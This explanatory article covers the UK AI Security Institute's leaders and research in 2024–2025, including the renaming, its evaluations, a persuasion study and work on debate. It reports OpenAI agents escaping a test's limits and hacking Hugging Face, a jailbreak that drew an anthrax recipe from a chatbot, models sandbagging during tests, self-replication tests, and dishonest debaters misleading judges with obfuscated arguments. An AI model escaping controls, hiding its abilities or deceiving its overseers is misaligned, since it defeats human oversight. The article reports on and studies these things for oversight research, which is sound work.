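# The UK AI Security Institute under Keir Starmer: leadership and research priorities, 2024–2025

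## Who led the institute after the 2024 election?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI systems, often before companies release them, and study the risks and possible remedies. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. After Labour won the July 2024 election, Keir Starmer's government kept the institute and, on 14 February 2025, renamed it the AI Security Institute. AISI is the abbreviation for both names. Throughout 2024 and 2025, the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

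AISI began as a taskforce, to which the Sunak government committed £100 million in April 2023 for work on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had a single AI researcher when he arrived that June. Within a year there were more than 30. The taskforce became a permanent body at the AI safety summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: running evaluations, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability,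 went to policy officials elsewhere in DSIT, leaving AISI to deal with risk. AISI is not a regulator. It has no say over whether a company releases a model, and it relies on companies agreeing to show it their models.

Three terms come up often in this work. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the founding paper, DSIT acknowledged that people dispute the term, and it allowed AISI to look at narrower systems too if they could do serious harm. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In one test described in the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), four AISI experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. An evaluation has no pass mark, and AISI does not certify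 any model as safe. *Alignment* means making AI systems act as people intend, without harmful aims or behaviour of their own.

A chair, a director, a chief technology officer and a chief scientist led the AI Security Institute (AISI). The chair, an outside figure with another career, recruited senior researchers and wrote the early progress reports. The director is the official in charge of the organisation. *Director AISI*, the institute's job advert of June 2026, lists the director's duties as policy, national security, operations, advice to ministers and dealings with other governments. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, built up the technical teams and their programme of work. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, was a senior researcher from Google DeepMind who specialised in alignment. Leung also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, a post that had previously been held outside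 AISI.

| Post | Holder | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | from June 2023 |
| Director | Oliver Ilott | from the founding to autumn 2025 |
| Director (interim) | Adam Beaumont | autumn 2025 to August 2026 |
| Director | Henry de Zoete | from August 2026 |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | May 2024 to September 2026 |
| Prime Minister's AI adviser | Matt Clifford | January to July 2025 |
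| Prime Minister's AI adviser | Jade Leung | August 2025 to September 2026 |

### Ian Hogarth stays as chair

Hogarth had founded the live-music start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual *State of AI* report since 2018. According to the UK government's June 2023 announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary as chair. He would also have delegated authority, modelled on the Covid-era Vaccine Taskforce, to allow quick decisions.

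Ian Hogarth kept his appointment after the change of government. The government register *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, last updated in February 2025, lists three consecutive terms: 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024, 12 December 2024 to 9 February 2025, and 10 February to 9 December 2025. The first term ended five months after Sunak's government did, so Starmer's ministers had to decide whether to keep a Sunak appointee. They reappointed him, at first for only two months. The change of term in February 2025 marks the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Some wikis wrongly give it as the date Hogarth left.

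The government does not seem to have announced a renewal of Hogarth's appointment beyond 9 December 2025, but he carried on. The New York Times interviewed him as chair in May 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *About* page still lists him in the post.

When Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, he owned shares in several companies it would deal with. He agreed terms for handling them with DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's most senior official. His holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI fell directly within the taskforce's scope. He sold the first three, along with a stake in Faculty that the agreement did not require him to sell, and arranged to receive no personal gain from the Stability AI shares. The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, so he gained nothing from any later rise. According to The New York Times, Anthropic was worth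 about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive".

Other parts of the agreement rely on recusal. Hogarth continued to work at Plural and chair Phasecraft. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving firms in which he had an interest, and out of Plural's decisions about companies within AISI's scope. He also agreed not to share confidential information with outside interests. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether a chair keeps information confidential than to verify a sale of shares.

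Hogarth was known for his views on AI risk before he joined the government. In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that learns and develops by itself, needs no supervision and can transform the world around it. He argued that a few companies were racing to build such systems with too little oversight, and that the result could escape human control and even destroy humanity.

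As chair, Hogarth put more emphasis on measurement in his writing. *AI Safety Institute*, his February 2024 progress report (Hogarth, 2024), set out four areas for testing: misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, and safeguards. Under autonomous systems, he listed a model's ability to copy itself, deceive people and create more powerful models. This is close to what he had warned about in the essay, but divided into parts that someone could test.

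Three months later, two months before the election, the AI Security Institute published his thoughts on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. A chatbot might give a criminal sensitive knowledge, as an uncensored search engine could, but an agent might also help commit the crime faster, on a larger scale or more skilfully than the person could alone. He expected agents to improve greatly, which he said left AISI unsure what they would be able to do by the end of 2025. He also defended the Sunak government's caution about legislating too early or too broadly, adding that "optimism does not mean blindly ignoring risks".

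Later events have supported the worry about agents. By May 2026 AISI had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human would usually need. Two months later several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) raised the incident with ministers. Hogarth's 2024 report had concentrated on malicious people using agents rather than on agents escaping their controls, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

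There is little evidence of Hogarth's private view of extreme risk after the election, so it would be a stretch to conclude that he stopped believing the 2023 essay. The progress reports were government publications, and the May 2024 one explicitly set out the prime minister's strategy. His best-known remark under Starmer is a single line from February that AISI's focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

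### Ilott, Beaumont and de Zoete

Oliver Ilott headed AISI with the title of director, although the founding paper had promised a search for a chief executive. According to the UK government's official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, he had worked on Brexit, led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce and served as deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister. He and Leung, AISI's two senior executives, both spoke publicly for the institute. In *Our First Year*, written twelve months after the Bletchley summit, when Starmer was in office, they still introduced AISI's work with the summit's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

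In August 2025 Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI. He still oversaw AISI, from one level up, but was now also responsible for promoting AI, under the heading "AI opportunities". Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, succeeded him as interim director of AISI. The institute did not announce the appointment at first, and confirmed it only after Transformer asked, the outlet reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

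To Transformer, Beaumont's appointment appeared to cement the focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw a step towards security and defence "and away from safety". What Beaumont said and did in the job only partly fits that reading, though his career makes it a natural guess. His opening statement was mostly about uncertainty. He said nobody knows what AI will look like in ten or thirty years, so government should "resist false certainty" and build up evidence. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, welcomed a "clearer, more focused remit" and listed exercises with national security partners. He also listed work one would not expect from a director who had turned away from safety, including a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself, experiments to catch models that hide their abilities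 during tests, and a partnership with Google DeepMind on alignment questions. When The New York Times asked about his fears in May 2026, he named AI's mimicry of human behaviour.

Beaumont was interim director for most of a year. In June 2026 AISI advertised for a permanent director, who would earn £100,000 to £162,500 and be expected to stay at least three years. By then the institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The advert describes the director as an equal co-leader with a chief research officer, who is responsible for scientific direction and technical capability.

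UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that Henry de Zoete took the job in August 2026 and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. According to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, he had been Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, and in that role had led the creation of AISI and the Bletchley summit. He had also co-founded Look After My Bills, a service that switched households to cheaper energy tariffs. His politics were further from Labour's than those of most people a Labour government hires. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, notes that he had advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit. He had returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time DSIT adviser on AI and investment.

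Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. According to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, his work on AI goes back to the 2023 taskforce, where he was head of safety, and he then held several senior posts at AISI. By the end of November 2026, he and de Zoete were writing to the prime minister together as AISI's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Of the people who have run AISI day to day, only Beaumont had no part in setting it up under Sunak.

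### Jade Leung between AISI and Downing Street

Leung's career had been in AI governance, the study of how societies should make decisions about AI. According to BusinessCloud, she co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020. She then advised OpenAI on governance and policy and became its governance lead in June 2022. In October 2023 she left for the British government, taking what Perrigo (2024), in *Jade Leung*, called a big pay cut. According to AISI's progress report, she became chief technology officer in May 2024, though press profiles usually say she joined in that role.

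Her public remarks on risk are mostly about who should make decisions about powerful AI. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), she argued that these decisions belong with a body that represents the public, and that there "aren't really legitimate sources" of them "aside from governments". In practice, a government that cannot examine a model has to rely on the developer's account of what it can do. By May 2026 she sounded more worried about whether governments could keep up. She told The New York Times that what kept her awake was the "relative speed of the technology" compared with that of the institutions that have to respond.

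On 15 August 2025 Starmer's government made her the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She replaced Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). Clifford's brief, set out in the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), was about carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations he had written. He was to advise on growing the AI sector, spreading AI through the economy, attracting talented people and founders, and strengthening Britain's own AI capability. He was also to act as an ambassador to the leading AI companies. The role was unpaid, and the brief did not mention risk.

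The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) gives Leung a much shorter and vaguer brief than Clifford's. She was to help make Britain the leading nation in unlocking the benefits of "transformative AI" (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society) and preparing for its impacts. The focus on preparation was new, and the job title no longer included "Opportunities". Even so, the government tied the post to economic growth and its Plan for Change, as it had with Clifford, and the announcement did not mention safety. Both advisers reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, but Leung, unlike Clifford, kept a post at AISI and split her time between the institute and No 10.

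Downing Street had a clear reason to want an adviser who also ran AISI's technical work. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Such an adviser knew those results first-hand and could explain them to the prime minister without waiting for a summary from the department.

Leung's appointment took up part of the AISI chief technology officer's time at an awkward moment. Ilott was promoted the same month. A reshuffle soon afterwards replaced Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, with Liz Kendall and made Kanishka Narayan the minister responsible for the institute. By October 2025 AISI also had a new interim director, and its chair was helping to run a venture capital fund. Transformer called it a transitional time.

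Leung's role also raised a problem of principle, because DSIT had separated the testing of AI from its promotion in 2023 and she now did both. A company hoping to invest in Britain might deal with a prime ministerial adviser who also led the technical work of the body testing its models. No public evidence suggests that this influenced a test, but the arrangement relied on her judgement instead of the separate teams in the original design.

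Downing Street seems to have gained more from the arrangement than AISI did, though AISI probably did not lose much in its first months, at least in output. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, and Beaumont described it as growing. But two later details suggest the strain was real. When Narayan thanked Leung in 2026, he named three achievements: building up AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine, and establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. The last two have little to do with testing models. And under the June 2026 job advert, a chief research officer would co-lead AISI and run its technical side, which looks like an attempt to give the scientists a leader of their own.

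Clifford later took what the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he was still chair of ARIA, the public agency that funds high-risk research. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026 that keeping both positions created "a clear conflict of interest". Hogarth, by contrast, had sold his stake in Anthropic to work for the government.

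Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and on 20 July he gave Narayan the first cabinet-level post for AI (Akin, *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister*, 2026). The new government also announced that it would dissolve DSIT and divide its work among other departments. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would lead an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet.

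In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the government announced that Leung would step back from both her full-time jobs at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to Ilott's taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised a new AI adviser "in due course".

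## What did the change from "Safety" to "Security" alter?

When the Starmer government renamed the institute in February 2025, it had been in office for seven months. It wanted AI to grow the economy and had a detailed plan for this, which the prime minister had endorsed. It also wanted to protect the country from the most serious risks, and for that it relied on AISI and on a law that ministers had promised but not yet drafted.

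### Growth, and a law that never came

Three weeks after the election, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that Matt Clifford would write the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The government published it on 13 January 2025. In the plan, Clifford (2025) wrote that AI could be the government's "single biggest lever" for its missions, especially growth. He wanted more computing power, data and skilled people, faster adoption in public services and business, and support for British companies so that the country would be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He proposed expanding public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get quicker planning approval and easier access to power. In his foreword to the official response, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Starmer called it a plan to make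 Britain "an AI superpower".

AISI had a small place in Clifford's recommendations. He counted it among Britain's strengths and recommended that the government keep funding and expanding its research. The government agreed. It added that DSIT would consult on legislation covering the most powerful models and that it intended to make AISI a statutory body, with spring 2025 as the delivery date. Parliament sets up a statutory body by law, which makes it harder for a minister to close or redirect. AISI was only a part of DSIT, so Kyle could rename it in a speech.

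The legislation originated in Labour's 2024 manifesto, which Computer Weekly quoted as promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". On 26 July 2024 Kyle told MPs that the new law would give AISI a permanent remit and that a consultation would follow "shortly", according to the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). In November he said the bill would turn companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make AISI independent of DSIT, Tech Monitor reported.

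Even then, ministers were proposing little that was new for the companies. The science minister, Lord Vallance, promised "new, binding requirements" in a Lords debate on 21 November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). But when peers asked about mandatory safety testing, he said the voluntary model was "the correct one". Two weeks later Kyle told MPs that developers would not face stricter testing conditions once the voluntary framework became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). Such a law would probably have served mainly to stop companies abandoning commitments they had already made.

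In early 2025 the government delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest because it feared a backlash from the new Trump administration, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. By June it had dropped the narrow bill for a broader one that would also cover copyright. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that the broader bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, possibly in May 2026. In early December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill. According to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), ministers planned to rely on the Online Safety Act, a crime bill amendment on child sexual abuse material, and AISI's continuing work.

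At the end of 2025, AISI still had no statutory basis, and companies still gave it access to their models voluntarily. The government's website now lists AISI under the Cabinet Office.

### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on "inclusive" and "ethical" AI that 60 countries endorsed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described that refusal as the first sign of a change in strategy.

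In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle presented security as a condition for growth, arguing that businesses will only use AI if they trust it. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but spent much of the speech on risks. He said state-backed hackers were using AI to write malicious code, and fraudsters had imitated bank officials on a live video call and stolen $25 million. He also said AISI's scientists were studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and how it might undermine human control.

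He also said that "they are not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination.

Under new arrangements also announced in the speech, a criminal misuse team inside AISI would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess scientific abilities that could be used for either medicine or weapons. AISI would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre for work on cyber-attacks.

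Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He did not name a country, but he had earlier cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of sudden progress, and just before giving the instruction he praised American companies for taking security seriously. The results would go to allies, not the public. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had been more open, saying that AISI would "make its work available to the world", though it allowed for withholding some results on security grounds.

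Near the end, Kyle turned to AI systems that act on their own. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of danger "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said that losing oversight and control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Security usually means protection against hostile people, and a system that escapes human control with no attacker involved is normally called a safety problem. Kyle kept this problem in AISI's remit under the new name. Ten days later he repeated Bengio's warning to Parliament, without the word "catastrophic".

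On the day of the speech, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, attributed the agreement to a new Sovereign AI unit, separate from AISI. Both sides would explore using AI to improve public services and speed up scientific discovery. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would also keep working with AISI on evaluations. The press release therefore presented Anthropic as both a partner for growth and a company whose models AISI tests.

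### A renewed focus on the same work

Official statements were inconsistent about whether the institute's focus had changed. In the press release, Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change, but this renewed focus" would protect citizens. Officials described the institute as "revitalised" and the announcement as a "reset". Hogarth said AISI's focus "from the start has been on security". In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". But in December Beaumont wrote that AISI had "shifted" to its more focused remit.

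AISI's founding paper gives Hogarth's position some support. In it, DSIT put both safety and security within AISI's scope, and argued that only governments could test for some national security risks because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The first of the paper's four evaluation priorities was misuse, including cybercrime and help with biological or chemical weapons.

The second priority, however, was AI's impact on society. Under this priority DSIT listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy, and elsewhere in the paper it suggested that AISI might build tools to find bias in training data. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, pointed out that the launch announcement had promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. She called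 the renaming a significant departure from that mandate.

She was right about bias. In Munich, Kyle said the scientists were "not looking into" free speech, while his written statement said their work "doesn't centre on" it or on bias. The written wording is softer and easier to reconcile with the 2023 documents, since AISI could have done some work on bias without putting it at the centre. But those documents don't support the idea that bias had never been part of AISI's job. Kyle did not say how much work on bias was under way, so the change may have removed a stated aim more than it ended active work.

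Kyle said the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. Jackson saw it as an attempt to move closer to the United States, whose vice-president, JD Vance, had just attacked "excessive regulation" in Paris. The government denied that its refusal to sign the Paris declaration had anything to do with American policy. But it reportedly delayed the AI bill because it feared Washington's reaction, so it is plausible that the same concern influenced the new name.

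### The critics

The fact-checking charity Full Fact objected to the narrower remit, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The government replied that other parts of DSIT dealt with bias. In a letter to Onwurah's Commons committee, Kyle (2025) cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and DSIT's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly.

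That is a reasonable answer to the concern that the government had stopped caring about bias, but it does less to explain who would check frontier models for it. AISI could examine some models before their public release, and Kyle did not say that either programme would have the same access.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the power of large technology companies, was concerned instead about the defence partnership. Khlaaf (2025) argued that frontier models have security weaknesses, and that an adversary could extract sensitive data used to train them. If AISI gave these models only "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny", it might clear them for military use before they were ready. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these risks, but said evaluation had to be independent and "insulated from industry partnerships".

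AISI would struggle to meet that standard while its testing depends on the companies' cooperation. Still, its published results do not suggest lenient testing. By December 2025 it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* did not link results to named companies, so readers could not tell whose safeguards were weakest.

### The work after the renaming

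In *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) summarised in May, AISI kept most of what DSIT had planned in 2023 and listed cyber misuse as one of six areas of risk. Some earlier reports of the renaming were therefore too sweeping, such as Infosecurity Magazine's claim that AISI would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats.

| Line of work | Founding paper, 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 |
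|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse | Included | Kept |
| Safeguards against misuse | Included | Kept |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept, mainly under "autonomous systems" |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Included | Kept, as "human influence" |
| Fraud and other crime | No separate area | Added, as "criminal misuse" |
| Effects of widespread use on jobs, markets and infrastructure | No separate area | Added, as "societal resilience" |
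| Bias, discrimination and privacy harms | Included | Dropped as a priority |

The criminal misuse work began with fairly simple tests. AISI and other government bodies wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. Some requests were openly harmful, while others could have had an innocent purpose. AISI reworded them to make a larger set and gave them to several models. Another AI model graded each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The tests measure whether a model will go along with a criminal request, but not whether its answer would help a criminal more than an internet search would. AISI planned to study that next.

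The team seems to have started slowly. Kyle launched it in February, but AISI was still advertising for someone to lead the work in July, UKTN reported. The agenda described child sexual abuse material, one of the main examples in the February announcement, as an "emerging area" that AISI was exploring.

Societal resilience, which AISI called a new activity for 2025, is harder to fit under the word "security". AISI planned to track how people and organisations use AI and to look for large-scale problems, such as overreliance on AI, labour market disruption, and market instability caused by many AI agents interacting. While ministers were describing a narrower institute, AISI was widening its work on society in some respects, though it left out bias.

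AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing, on 18 December 2025. The best models could complete apprentice-level cyber-attack tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. AISI said in the report that models still struggled with attacks that had several stages, but by May 2026 they could complete the 32-step simulated attack.

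Loss of control had its own chapter. AISI tested models on tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted. The tasks were simpler than their real-world equivalents, so a 60% score does not mean a model could escape 60% of the time.

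Another chapter, on society, included a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. The inclusion of this research suggests that the institute had not turned entirely to national security.

### The persuasion study

The clearest example of work that continued is a study of political persuasion, which AISI and several universities published in the journal *Science* on 4 December 2025. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was one of its two senior authors. The AI Safety Institute had hired him before the election to lead its research on societal impacts.

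*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 AI models. The researchers had told the model to argue for one of 707 positions, and they measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

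Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. Reading 200 words by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points, while talking to the same model moved it by about 9. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The team then studied why some models were more persuasive than others. Larger models were more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. Further training after the main run could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released several months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one this model ranked highest. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. Tailoring arguments to the individual,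 which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI warned against concluding that false claims persuade people better than true ones. A model that makes more and more claims may run out of reliable facts.

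The experiments may overstate the danger outside the laboratory. The researchers recruited paid online participants, and AISI said it was unclear how many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot. In a separate experiment described in AISI's Trends Report, people who used AI to look up political issues ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet themselves.

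The 2023 launch announcement included misinformation among the social harms, and AISI was still studying it ten months after Kyle's speech. This research also came close to free speech, a subject he had ruled out, but the researchers measured how AI changes people's opinions and how accurate its claims are, without deciding which political views a model should be allowed to express.

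## What did Geoffrey Irving say about alignment research?

Most of AISI's published tests measure what existing models can do. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, was more concerned with future models, whose work people may not be able to check. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and led its Reflection Team, then led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. At the two companies he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. According to his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, he left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at AISI, started in April 2024 and later became chief scientist.

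Irving explained his move to the institute in *Why I joined AISI* (2024). He thought safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI. Every technical approach still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. He expected researchers to find good solutions with enough time. He also thought too few people were working on coordination, meaning ways for companies, governments and the public to agree on safer choices, and that there was a particular shortage of senior researchers willing to do technical work close to policy.

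Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside an AI company can speed up AI development as well as make AI safer. He thought the benefits often outweighed this drawback, but found the argument "uneasy to live in day to day".

### Safety cases

AISI already had people running evaluations when Irving was deciding whether to join, so he asked what he would do there. Someone asked him what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. At first, he spent most of his time on one of them, the safety case.

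Following a Ministry of Defence standard, the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For a weak model, the argument can be short because tests show that the model lacks the abilities it would need to escape human control. Once a model has those abilities, its developer has to argue that it would not use them, and good behaviour in tests is not enough to prove this.

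Nobody could write a full safety case for such a model in 2024, so AISI planned to publish sketches that set out the argument in detail and show what is missing. Its alignment team later organised its research around these sketches. In *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* (2025), the team proposed turning each idea for alignment into a sketch and working with outside researchers to fill the gaps. From July 2025 AISI could pay some of those researchers through a grant fund, the Alignment Project.

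*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases from the standpoint of engineers in other industries, who have used safety cases for much longer. In established practice, a safety case helps people reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to use one to justify a system they have already built. This criticism is fair for arguments that a finished model is too weak to do harm, but it applies less well to AISI's main alignment sketch, because that argument begins with how the developer trains the model and continues while the model is in use.

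### How debate works, and how it fails

Training rewards a model for answers its judges approve of, so if the judges cannot tell good answers from bad ones, it will reward answers that merely look good. Scalable oversight tries to address this by using AI to help people judge answers. Irving's best-known proposal of this kind is debate, which he published in 2018 with two OpenAI colleagues, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.

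Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI has written a large change to a program and another AI reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes a single step, in which the function calls a software library.
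4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.
6. The judge looks up the version.

The judge never has to understand the whole program, because each round narrows the dispute. If the debaters halve an argument of 1,024 steps each time, they reach a single step after ten rounds. But the method only works if the honest debater knows which half contains the mistake.

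A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose it wants to convince the judge that 91 is prime. It claims that 91 has no divisor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9, which together would prove it. The honest debater disputes the second claim, the judge divides 91 by 7, and the liar loses. Now suppose the number is hundreds of digits long and is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can still use a quick test to learn that it is not prime, but finding a divisor is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on nobody being able to do it. The honest debater knows that one of the liar's claims is false but has to guess which. It will almost always pick a true claim, so the liar wins. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

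Irving had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to try debate with people in place of AI systems. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes several rounds of finding ways to cheat and changing the rules to prevent them. When dishonest debaters gave evasive answers, the team made both sides set out explicit claims. When dishonest debaters used vague wording and later changed what they meant, the team let opponents question a copy of the debater that had not seen the later argument.

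Barnes and Christiano then found a problem they could not fix, called obfuscated arguments. A debater defending a wrong answer picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim and then repeats the process. After enough repetitions, some of the claims are false, and the debater can use them to support almost anything without knowing which ones they are. As far as they could tell, this worked for every physics question Barnes and Christiano had been studying.

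They did not think the prime number trick would fool a judge for long, because people could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics arguments worried them more because honest ones looked much the same. Honest arguments were also long, and a single error in any of many places could ruin them.

### What the 2025 papers proposed

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels the estimate for it too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. A human judge settles the last one. The prover gains only if it labels the estimate correctly, and it gains more when the estimate is further off.

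Suppose a dishonest prover makes 100 subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing.

The new rules also make the honest prover's task harder. An estimator can cast a little doubt on every step, and these doubts add up in a long chain of reasoning. The proof therefore requires the honest argument to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ (rho). The chance of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ times the chance of an error in any one subclaim. If eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, two of the eight would have to be wrong before the majority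 disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 12 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 12.

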